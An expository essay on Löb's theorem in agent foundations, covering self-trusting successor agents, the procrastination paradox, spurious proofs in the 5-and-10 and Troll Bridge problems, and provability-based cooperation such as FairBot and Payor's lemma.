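An agent can act on proofs in T even though it cannot prove that it is right to do so. Once it has finished a proof of b → G, it has that theorem itself and does not need a reflection statement.

Knowing only that a proof exists can also be enough. If T proves no false Σ1 sentence, then T proves A whenever it proves □A, so an agent that has proved □A can search for a proof of A and will eventually find one.

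The parent can use the successor's finished proofs too. For each particular number p,

T ⊢ Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) → A.

For each number p, T proves the implication "if p codes a proof of A, then A". If p does code a proof of A, then T proves A, and so proves the implication. If it doesn't, T proves ¬Prf(p, ⌜A⌝), and the implication follows again. So if the successor sends over a proof, the parent can check it and accept the result. But unless T proves A, it does not prove the generalisation "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A", which is equivalent to □A → A. The parent needs this generalisation because it has to decide whether to trust the successor before the successor has found any proofs.

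We also can't use the rule while assuming that the successor opens the gate fully. T + b₃ proves □(b₃ → G), but the rule applies to theorems of T, not of T + b₃. The rule's justification also fails for T + b₃, because the sentence it proves, □(b₃ → G), is a false Σ1 sentence. Removing the box here would be the reverse of the mistake in step 8 of the puzzle about 2 = 1, which added a box to a line that depended on an assumption.

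The parent can easily prove □(b → G) → □(b → G), which means that if the successor has proved that b achieves the goal, then it is a theorem of T that b achieves the goal. This is a tautology and does not help. The parent's goal is a dry village, so it needs b → G to be true, not just provable in T.

Perhaps the parent could accept a weaker standard, under which an action is acceptable if it is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence P for each action b such that

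T ⊢ P ↔ ((b → G) ∨ □P).

Since T ⊢ □P → P, Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ P, whatever b is. Like Henkin's sentence, P is provable simply because its own provability would make it true. So although P appears to express the weaker standard, an agent that used it could justify opening the gate fully.

### Can a theory assert its own soundness?

Yudkowsky introduced his cartoon proof with the claim that "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". On 28 March 2023, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked why we should think Löb's theorem shows this, since the theorem doesn't mention soundness.

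The reader tested the claim by putting ⊥ for C in the theorem and obtained

□¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥,

When C is ⊥, Löb's axiom becomes □¬□⊥ → □⊥, "if T proves that it is consistent, then it is inconsistent". The statement "if T proves that it is consistent, then it is consistent" is not an instance of the axiom. It comes from adding an extra "→ C" to the end of the axiom, which makes the formula equivalent to the reflection statement for C, □C → C. When C is ⊥, the formula is equivalent to Con(T), so T does not prove it if T is consistent.

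A theory with every reflection statement is inconsistent, though the reader also doubted this and suggested that it might prove every "positive" statement but not the negations. The reflection statements cover negations too, and a single one is enough to make the theory inconsistent if it concerns a sentence that the theory refutes, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

The challenge was still useful, because the slogan is loose in two places. "Soundness" means that every theorem is true, and by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. T therefore has no single sentence that says "all my theorems are true". The nearest substitute is the infinite list of reflection statements □A → A, one for each A. The exact result is then:

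T proves □A → A for exactly those sentences A that it proves.

A theory is inconsistent if it includes PA, a program can list its axioms, and it proves every reflection statement for its own provability.

The word "assert" in the slogan is also imprecise. If we add all the reflection statements for PA to PA, we get a theory whose axioms are all true and which asserts the soundness of PA but not its own. A theory can also have an axiom that asserts the theory's own soundness, and the slogan is right about theories of this kind. One example is the theory T + Z from the discussion of 2 = 1, which has the self-referential axiom Z and is inconsistent.

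The post *Löb’s theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* uses a better verb, but it first explains □C → C as "if C is provable in PA, then it is a theorem of PA". Read literally, this is the tautology □C → □C. It then gives the correct explanation, that C is true if it is provable.

### What would happen if an agent did trust itself?

The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory that proves all its own reflection statements, but the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show what an agent might do with such a theory.

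An agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, the same program faces the same choice at the next step. The agent presses the button now unless it can prove that someone will press it anyway.

The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. It assumes that whatever it proves is true, so it concludes that the goal is achieved either way and that it may do nothing now. The same argument is available at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

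This argument assumes very little about the agent beyond its trust in the next agent's proofs. An agent based on ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, cannot complete the argument, because ZFC does not prove its own reflection statements, so the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC "solves the procrastination paradox". A way around the obstacle should therefore not give the agent so much trust that the paradox returns.

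### Trusting only a weaker theory

We say that one theory *trusts* another if, for every formula φ(x), the first proves "for every n, if the other theory proves φ(n), then φ(n)". No consistent theory of the kind we are considering trusts itself, but a theory can trust a weaker one.

Letting the agent assume that it is reliable does not remove the obstacle. The agent would then do b if T proves Con(T) → (b → G), that is, if T proves that b achieves the goal provided that T is consistent. By the deduction theorem and its converse, this is the same as acting on proofs in T + Con(T). A successor with the same rule also acts on proofs in T + Con(T), so the parent now needs reflection statements for T + Con(T) rather than for T.

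We can start the agent with a proof system several levels above ZFC. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A parent that uses T₇ can use these axioms to approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares, who describe this version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposal, do not find it particularly satisfactory.

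An agent that starts with a stronger theory can still rewrite itself only finitely many times. If we combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one, a parent using the combined theory can trust each of them, but it has to choose a particular Tₙ for its successor, which leaves only n further rewrites. Logicians can continue the construction past this combined theory using infinite ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. But every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the agent still runs out of rewrites.

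Each successor is also weaker at mathematics than its parent. In the hydra game, Hercules cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut, and he always eventually wins. For each particular height, PA proves that he beats every hydra of that height, but PA does not prove that he wins at all heights. A theory that assumes whatever PA proves is true does prove this, because PA proves that each case is provable in PA. If that theory's successor uses PA, it can't prove the general result.

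### An endless sequence of theories

To avoid running out of theories, we might look for an endless sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … in which each theory includes T and trusts the next. The simplest definition takes Dₙ to be T plus axioms that state trust in Dₙ₊₁, but Löb's theorem shows that this definition fails.

Let C be the sentence "every Dₙ is inconsistent", and suppose within T that □C. Each Dₙ includes T, so it proves C, and therefore proves that Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Dₙ trusts Dₙ₊₁, so Dₙ proves a contradiction. This holds for every n, so T ⊢ □C → C, and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ C. Each Dₙ therefore proves that Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, and because Dₙ trusts Dₙ₊₁, Dₙ is itself inconsistent.

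Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the sequence by adding a condition to each trust axiom. Let T be PA, and let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The axioms of Dₙ now state that *if ψ(n)*, then whatever Dₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZF is consistent, every ψ(n) is true, and PA can confirm each one by checking the number n, so each theory trusts the next. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, since that would prove ZF consistent. The argument for inconsistency needs this general statement, so it no longer works.

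If ZF is consistent, so is D₀. Suppose instead that D₀ proves a contradiction. Its proof must use a false axiom. The axioms of PA are true, so the false one is a trust axiom, which means that ψ(0) is true and that D₁ proves something false. D₁ must then have a false trust axiom too, so ψ(1) is true, and so on for every n, which implies that ZF is consistent. A theory slightly stronger than PA that can express truth for sentences of PA can carry out this argument. It could also check the supposed contradiction in D₀, so it would prove that ZF is consistent. ZF can prove whatever this theory proves about numbers, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

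The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. To show this, we repeat the argument from Löb's theorem with C as "every Dₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent". Suppose □C. Then Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF were consistent, ψ(n) would be true and Dₙ could infer from this result that ZF is inconsistent, which is a contradiction. Dₙ therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent. So T ⊢ □C → C, and Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ C.

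This is a problem for agents too. "ZF is inconsistent" is a Σ1 sentence, and presumably a false one, so we can no longer rely on these theories when they prove that a search will succeed. The procrastination paradox also returns. An agent that uses D₀ can put off pressing the button because it trusts the next agent, which uses D₁ and can do the same. Nobody presses the button, even though each agent has a valid proof that somebody will.

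Fallenstein and Soares report a more promising sequence of theories, each of which proves only truths. Each theory trusts the next only for statements of the form "for every t, ψ(t)", where a program can decide ψ(t) for each t. "For every t, the AI does not destroy the world before time t" has this form if the environment is computable. A comparison of total expected rewards also has this form if the rewards are computable and the agent discounts later ones. The agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely. But this limited trust does not cover claims that something happens at some unspecified time, such as "somebody eventually presses the button".

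### Trust with a parameter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets the parent and the successor use the same theory. We add a new symbol k to the language of PA. It stands for some natural number, but the axioms do not say which. Let K be PA together with the following axiom for each formula φ(k):

if k > 0 and K proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1).

If K proves that it can prove a statement, it can infer the statement itself, but only if k is positive, and each time it must reduce k by one in the statement. K does not prove that k is positive. If it did, it would prove its own consistency, because a contradiction does not mention k and so is still a contradiction after we reduce k.

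K is consistent because its axioms are true of the natural numbers whatever value we give k. If k is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition is false. Suppose all the axioms are true when k is n. Then everything K proves is also true when k is n. So if K proves φ(k), then φ(n) is true, which is what the new axiom requires when k is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of k.

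To use K, an agent needs a goal that it can measure in steps. Let G(k) be "the village stays dry for the next k nights", counted from the night on which the agent acts. The successor starts work tomorrow and does b only if K proves b → G(k). The parent reasons as follows:

1. If k is 0, there are no nights to consider, so G(k) is true.
2. If k > 0 and the successor does b, then K proves b → G(k), so b → G(k − 1) is true. The village stays dry for k − 1 nights from tomorrow.
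3. If building the successor does not cause a flood tonight, the village stays dry for k nights from tonight.

So K proves a → G(k), and the parent can build the successor. The parent has met the same standard it expects of the successor, so the successor can reuse the argument. The axioms of K are true for every value of k, so from outside we can see that a → G(n) is true for every n and that the village never floods.

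K also avoids the procrastination paradox. An agent that considers putting off pressing the button can prove only that the button will be pressed *if k > 0*. This is not enough for it to depart from its fallback, so it presses the button. For the same reason, it can't leave the button to a successor merely because the successor acts on proofs in K.

K is more attractive than the sequence that proves ZF inconsistent, because K proves no false statements about ordinary arithmetic and never runs out of generations. But it is hard to say what an agent would mean by k, since k measures nothing in the agent's environment and the agent can never find out its value. We know that the village stays dry for any number of nights because we can consider K with every value of k, but the agent, reasoning in K, has only one unknown value.

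## What follows when an agent proves statements about its own actions?

An agent cannot approve a successor like itself because T proves too few reflection statements, but an agent reasoning about its own next action can have trouble because T proves too many. What the agent does depends on what it proves, so a proof that it will act in a certain way may cause it to act that way. In that case T can prove "if it is provable that the agent will act this way, then it will", and by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent will act this way.

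In the three cases below, we label each supposition by whether it assumes a sentence is true or assumes it is provable. We assume that T proves only truths. At first, we also pretend that agents can search all the proofs in T, so they find a proof exactly when one exists. No real program can do this, because an unsuccessful search would never end. We discuss programs with a limited search last.

### Five dollars or ten dollars

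An agent has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it gets the amount on the bill. It knows these rules and its own program. The program looks for a proof in T of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

This program takes the $5, even though it looks sensible. Let φ be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

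1. Suppose that φ is *provable*, that is, □φ.
2. The agent finds a proof in which taking 5 is better, so it takes 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. It does not take 10, so the second half of φ is true because its condition is false.
5. Discharging the supposition gives T ⊢ □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ φ.

So there is a proof of φ, and the agent finds it and takes 5.

We can discharge the supposition □φ at step 5 because steps 2 to 4 never apply necessitation to a line that depends on it, and the only other facts they use are about the agent's program and the rules of the game, which T proves without any supposition. The argument needs the supposition that φ is provable. If we supposed only that φ is true, we could not conclude that the agent finds a proof of it, and step 2 would fail.

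The statements proved here are all true. T also proves "if I take 10, I get 10", which follows from the rules of the game. The two claims about taking 10 are compatible because each is a material implication, which is true whenever its condition is false. Together they correctly imply that the agent does not take 10. The proof of φ is a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but φ is true only because the agent finds the proof and therefore does not take 10.

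### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The standard remedy is the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether T proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once.

The chicken rule breaks the argument at step 2. Suppose again that φ is provable. T also proves that taking 10 gives 10, so T proves that the agent does not take 10. The rule then makes the agent take 10, which makes φ false. We have derived □φ → ¬φ instead of □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

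If T proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out this threat. If T proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take it, and T would have proved something false. So T rules out neither action, and it proves only one payoff for each, because two different payoffs for the same action would rule that action out. The agent therefore compares the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

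The drawback is that the agent can never prove what it is going to do, at least while it has more than one option. It also cannot prove in T that the rule will never be triggered, because there is no sentence that T proves to be unprovable in T.

An agent that takes the action with the highest proven payoff gets similar protection without a separate rule. If it proved that it would not take 10, it could also prove that taking 10 gives the highest payoff on its list, since a false condition implies anything. It would then take 10, unless another action tied with it. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* uses an agent of this type because spurious proofs do not easily mislead it.

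### The Troll Bridge argument

Demski credits the results in his post to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also stay off the bridge and take a worse route through a stream. Here T is PA, and the payoffs are:

- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent (□⊥);
- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent;
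- 0 if the agent does not cross.

The agent chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It crosses if PA proves that crossing gives +10. Otherwise it crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives 0, since PA proves that not crossing gives 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that crossing gives +10, so the agent would cross. This is the dumb reason for crossing that the troll punishes.

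Let X be "the agent crosses" and let B be the implication "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

| Step | Claim | Reason | Suppositions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B | suppose that B is *provable* | □B |
| 2 | X | suppose that X is *true* | □B, X |
| 3 | PA proves that crossing gives +10 or that it gives 0 | step 2 and the agent's program | □B, X |
| 4 | □¬X | steps 1 and 3 give two different payoffs for crossing | □B, X |
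| 5 | PA proves that crossing gives +10 | step 4; a false condition implies anything | □B, X |
| 6 | □X | step 5; PA can verify that the agent crosses if there is such a proof | □B, X |
| 7 | □⊥ | steps 4 and 6 | □B, X |
| 8 | the payoff is −10 | steps 2 and 7 and the troll's rule | □B, X |
| 9 | B | discharge X | □B |
| 10 | □B → B | discharge □B | none |
| 11 | B | Löb's theorem | none |

PA therefore proves that crossing leads to the explosion. Steps 3 to 7 show that PA would be inconsistent if the agent crossed, so if PA is consistent, the agent does not cross.

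The post's version is shorter, and a reader of the earlier sections should object to it in two places. First, it goes directly from step 3 to the inconsistency of PA, on the ground that PA has proved +10 = −10 or 0 = −10. But PA has proved only that crossing has two different payoffs, which refutes X. To get a contradiction, PA must also prove X, and we have supposed only that X is true. Steps 5 and 6 fill this gap. The box on X comes from the agent's program and from provability of provability, not from applying necessitation to a supposition.

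Second, the post supposes X before □B and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming X. Löb's theorem does not generally hold under an assumption. The proof can be repaired by discharging both suppositions first, as in the table, and then applying the theorem to the whole implication B. B already contains X as its condition, so X is not needed as a separate assumption when the theorem is applied.

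With these repairs, the deduction is valid. Someone who dislikes its conclusion has to object to the agent's rule, the proof system, or the reading of "if I cross" as a material implication.

### What does "if I cross" mean?

B is true because the agent does not cross. This does not imply that the bridge would have exploded if the agent had crossed. If PA is consistent, the troll would have left the bridge alone.

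Demski finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should arguably be uncertain. The agent also seems to reason as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to the decision itself, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that relies on proofs in PA cannot know that it is.

He compares the agent with one that follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. In a standard counterexample, a lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. An agent following the theory would seem to avoid smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, crossing is evidence of an inconsistency. The proof-based agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and looks at what follows, so it treats its own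 action as an observation.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane when paraphrased. In the paraphrase, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski accepted this paraphrase but did not agree that the reasoning is obviously sane. A chess player might see that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. It would be odd for her to reject the move by reasoning that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

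The commenter replied that a player who isn't sure of the checkmate may sensibly use such a heuristic. Demski eventually agreed that a move that looks bad can be evidence of bad moves to come. He still objected to circular reasoning in which the move looks bad only because bad moves would follow, and bad moves would follow only because the player had made a bad move. He was less sure that the proof-based agent makes this error. The agent has an independent reason to stay off the bridge, since it cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

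Another commenter distinguished the agent's point of view from an observer's. An observer who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, when deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. I think this describes the fault correctly, but it does not provide a replacement for material implication. The agent's program is fixed, so asking what would happen if it did something else means asking about a mathematical impossibility, and the commenter does not explain how to answer such a question.

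A commenter also proposed adding a causal order to logic and accepting only those proofs about payoffs that do not run causally backwards. In reply to a related suggestion, someone asked whether the restriction would forbid a useful proof if a bridge is safe exactly if there is a proof that it is safe. The answer was that one could prove this bridge safe without mentioning one's own action. The questioner then changed the condition to "safe exactly if I would cross". The answer was that this equivalence alone cannot justify crossing, because it also holds if the bridge is unsafe and I stay away.

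(The last exchange is about 5-and-10 as much as about trolls. A true equivalence between an action and an outcome may hold only because of what the agent happens to do.)

### Changing the agent's rule

A commenter named Stuart objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended so heavily on its default action. Demski also replied that if we change the agent, we can change the troll to match, so that it still punishes crossing for a dumb reason.

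Perhaps the problem is that the agent cannot take risks. In a second version of the argument, the agent assigns probabilities to its actions and gives probability zero to anything that its logic refutes. Its rule is:

1. If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
2. If the probability of not crossing is zero, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and don't cross if there is a tie.

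The first two clauses are a chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the first clause.

Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so the expected payoff of crossing cannot have been higher than that of not crossing. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the first clause, so the troll blows up the bridge. Discharging both suppositions and applying Löb's theorem again proves that crossing gives −10. This version does not need the step from X to □X, because the troll's response depends on the agent's reason for crossing rather than on the consistency of PA.

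This agent's refusal to cross is not justified, because it could assign a tiny probability to crossing for the wrong reason and accept the risk. Instead, it refuses however small the damage from an explosion would be. In Demski's example, the explosion has a payoff of −0.000001 and a safe crossing has a payoff of +10.

The troll can treat random exploration as another dumb reason to cross. Like the chicken rule, exploration is meant to keep every action possible, and crossing at random now and then might otherwise let the agent learn from experience that the bridge is safe. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that one kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it discovers the Löbian argument. A simple reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning keeps crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, even though the troll can spoil its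 exploration too.

Dropping the chicken rule is not an easy solution, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. Demski considers that we may need an entirely different account of what would happen if an agent acted otherwise, and that Troll Bridge may just be too hard. He does not expect such trolls to matter much in practice. The example is meant to test theories of counterfactuals, and I think it succeeds because it shows that a rule that prevents one kind of Löbian proof can make another one work.

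The remaining objection concerns the proof system. A real agent examines only finitely many proofs, and the set of sentences it can prove is not closed under modus ponens, so the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to that set. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find the Löbian one. Whether it can find that proof within its limit depends on the proof's length, which we discuss after the case of cooperation.

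### Cooperation between programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The players can also be programs that read each other's source code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) showed that programs can cooperate at a Nash equilibrium (where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) without being nearly identical or coordinating beforehand.

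The simplest such program is FairBot, which *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes in a short account of these tournaments. It cooperates if T proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. Let two programs follow this rule, perhaps with quite different code, and let P and Q be the sentences "the first cooperates" and "the second cooperates". From the programs' code,

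T ⊢ P ↔ □Q and T ⊢ Q ↔ □P.

Let C be P ∧ Q, "both cooperate". Suppose that C is provable. Then P and Q are both provable, so each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, which gives C. Discharging the supposition, we get T ⊢ □C → C. Löb's theorem then gives T ⊢ C, so both programs cooperate.

We never assume that C is true, and doing so would not help. Suppose both players follow the rule "I cooperate exactly if you do", without a box. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy this rule, so it doesn't determine which will happen. With the box, when FairBot plays against itself, "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to its own provability. That makes it one of Henkin's sentences, which are provable by Löb's theorem, so FairBot cooperates.

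If T proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof of cooperation and defects. Critch (2016) emphasises that this form of cooperation does not depend on how the opponent is implemented, unlike earlier constructions that test whether two programs are equal.

The proof that makes FairBot cooperate has the same structure as the one that makes the first agent take $5. In both cases, the agent makes the proof's conclusion true by acting on it. FairBot's conclusion, "both of us cooperate", describes what happens. The first agent's conclusion, "if I take 10, I get 0", is supposed to describe an alternative, but it is true whenever the agent does not take 10, whatever taking 10 would have yielded.

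### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. His lemma is:

If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gives the proof.

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x) (tautology)
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) (necessitation and distribution)
3. T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x (hypothesis)
4. T ⊢ □x → x (lines 2 and 3)
5. T ⊢ □(□x → x) (necessitation applied to line 4)
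6. T ⊢ x (lines 5 and 3)

Löb's theorem would give line 6 directly from line 4. Payor's proof instead uses the hypothesis a second time. It needs neither a specially constructed sentence like L nor provability of provability. The lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) observes.

Critch's follow-up post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, uses x to mean "everyone in the group cooperates". It calls the group *trustworthy* if □x → x holds, that is, if the group cooperates once it verifies that it will. The hypothesis of the lemma is that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. By line 2, a group that verifiably cooperates is verifiably trustworthy, so by the hypothesis, verified cooperation makes the group cooperate. This means that the group is trustworthy. Since we have just proved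 this, the group is verifiably trustworthy, so it cooperates.

The outer box is essential. Without it, the hypothesis would be T ⊢ (□x → x) → x, and x would not follow. Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample because, as we saw, T proves (□G → G) → G but not G. The proof fails because line 2 leads to □(□x → x), while the altered hypothesis requires □x → x itself. The group's members can follow the rule "cooperate if trustworthiness has been *verified*" by searching for proofs, but they can't follow "cooperate if trustworthiness is *true*" in this way.

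The same difference appears in possible-world models. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a short proof of the lemma using possible worlds. Suppose the hypothesis, □(□x → x) → x, is true at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so there is a world v accessible from u where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world w accessible from v where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at w, a contradiction. The lemma fails without the outer box. To see this, take a single world from which no world is accessible, and let x be false there. Then □x is true and □x → x is false, so (□x → x) → x is true although x is false.

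By Löb's axiom, □(□x → x) → x is equivalent in T to □x → x, so T proves it only for sentences x that T proves. The lemma therefore does not make this formula a law, and here the formula follows from the programs' code.

We should also be careful about discharging the hypothesis. Call it h. Line 3 uses h as a truth, but line 5 applies necessitation to a line that depends on h, so it uses h as a theorem. What we may infer is

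(h ∧ □h) → x,

not h → x. In T, h → x is equivalent to the formula behind the "proof" that 2 = 1.

Critch applies Payor's lemma to three programs, each of which may use its own extension of PA. The group verifies a statement if all three theories prove it. Each program cooperates if its own theory proves that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if the group verifies that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. Together, the three rules give the hypothesis of the lemma, so everyone cooperates. The simpler rule "cooperate if my theory proves that everyone cooperates" also works, but Critch estimates that a proof from scratch takes about 18 lines with Löb's theorem and six with Payor's lemma.

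He describes such programs as unexploitable, which is correct if they all use the same sound theory T. By Löb's axiom, T then proves that the group is trustworthy only if it also proves that everyone cooperates, so no program cooperates while another defects. The guarantee can fail if the programs use different theories. Suppose one program uses PA + Con(PA), and its only partner is assigned PA but always defects. PA refutes "everyone cooperates", so the group could verify that statement only if PA were inconsistent. The first program's theory proves that PA is consistent. It therefore proves that the group never verifies its cooperation and so is vacuously trustworthy, and the first program cooperates with a defector.

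### Programs with a limited search

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Let □≤ₙA mean that A has a proof in T of at most n symbols. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a limited version of FairBot that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most n symbols that its opponent cooperates with it.

One might expect DupocBot to defect against itself. It needs a short proof that it cooperates, but it cooperates only if there is such a proof, and so on without end. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, published in 2019, shows that it cooperates if n is large enough. In the form that we need, the theorem concerns a formula φ(n) in which n is the only free variable:

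If T ⊢ "for every n > n₁, □≤ₙφ(n) → φ(n)" for some number n₁, then there is a number n₂ such that, for every n > n₂, T proves φ(n) in at most n symbols.

The theorem that T proves has to include the quantifier "for every n". For a particular n, T proves □≤ₙA → A whatever A is, because there are only finitely many short candidates to check, just as it proves Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) → A for a particular p. So we can't infer anything about A from a single instance. We need one proof, of fixed length, that covers every n. We can then specialise it to a particular n by writing n in binary, which takes only about log n symbols and leaves most of the limit for the rest of the argument.

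Let φ(n) be the statement "DupocBot with limit n cooperates with itself". If φ(n) is provable within n symbols, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates. T can prove this implication for all n at once, so the theorem implies that DupocBot cooperates with itself for every sufficiently large n, though it does not specify how large n must be.

The theorem also answers the objection that a limited search avoids the Troll Bridge problem. Limiting an agent's search changes which proofs it finds but does not weaken PA. Let Bₙ be "if the agent with limit n crosses, the payoff is −10". Suppose that Bₙ has a proof within n symbols and that the agent crosses. The agent has then found a proof that crossing gives +10 or 0, and combining the two proofs gives a proof in PA that the agent does not cross. But the agent's search ends, so PA can also prove by calculation that the agent crosses. PA is therefore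 inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. PA can carry out this argument for all n at once, so by the theorem, an agent with a large enough limit finds a proof of Bₙ and reaches the certainty that troubled Demski.

Critch's proof relied on assumptions about how efficiently things can be written in an unspecified proof system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces that system with PA plus names for the actions "cooperate" and "defect" and an axiom that one name denotes 0 and the other 1. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

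| Critch's assumption | Its status in the new system |
|---|---|
| The system can express every computable function. | This holds because the system includes PA. |
| The number n takes about log n symbols to write. | This holds because the system writes numbers in binary. |
| The system can abbreviate long expressions. | The new proof does not use abbreviations. |
| Checking a proof of length m inside the system takes a proof whose length is at most proportional to m. | A theorem replaces this assumption, with a polynomial of degree 16 as the bound. |

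The important change is the last one, to the bounded counterpart of necessitation. If A has a proof of length m, this rule bounds the length of a proof that A has such a proof. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16 in m, which grows far faster than m. It is still good enough, because the Löbian argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most some power of log n, and the result stays well below n when n is large. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but Lean's small checking program verifies each inference, so a reader mainly has to trust that the definitions express what they should.

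Bounded Löb also let Duclaux and colleagues correct an example in earlier work by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. The program in the example defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Once its proof-search limit is large enough, it defects against everyone, including a program that always cooperates, although its designers thought it would cooperate with that program. If it is provable that the program defects, then "I cooperate" is refutable, so "if I cooperate, you defect" is provable and the program defects. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect. As in the 5-and-10 problem, the program acts on a spurious proof, here about the opponent's response.

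Limits on search create a further difficulty that Löb's theorem does not resolve. Some programs act only if another search fails, and a proof of that failure may be too long to find. Consider a program that obeys a chicken rule. It searches for a proof of at most n symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the system would have proved a falsehood. So no such proof exists and the program defects, although we can establish that it defects by running the search until it fails.

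The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, the second condition requires a proof that FairBot's search fails. PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency, so the unlimited version of PrudentBot uses a stronger theory for that check. When searches are limited, the question is whether the system can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer. They settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs in their main table and show how the other nine depend on such questions.

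## Does stating trust differently remove the obstacle?

PrudentBot needs a stronger theory than PA because PA cannot prove its own consistency. The parent in the sluice-gate example rejects a safe successor for the same reason. To approve the successor, the parent would need the implication □(b₃ → G) → (b₃ → G), which T does not prove. Perhaps a better account of trust would not require this implication. We can test such an account by checking whether it lets the parent approve the successor, and whether it still does so when the successor follows the parent's own rule.

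### Naming the proof

The sentence □A states only that some proof of A exists. Suppose we name the proof instead, and write t:A for "t codes a proof of A", which we earlier wrote as Prf(t, ⌜A⌝). Then for each particular number t,

T ⊢ t:A → A.

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) calls this principle explicit reflection. Gödel suggested it in a 1938 lecture, and Artemov and Strassen proved it independently in 1992. T proves it because either t codes a proof of A, so that T proves A, or T can refute t:A by calculation.

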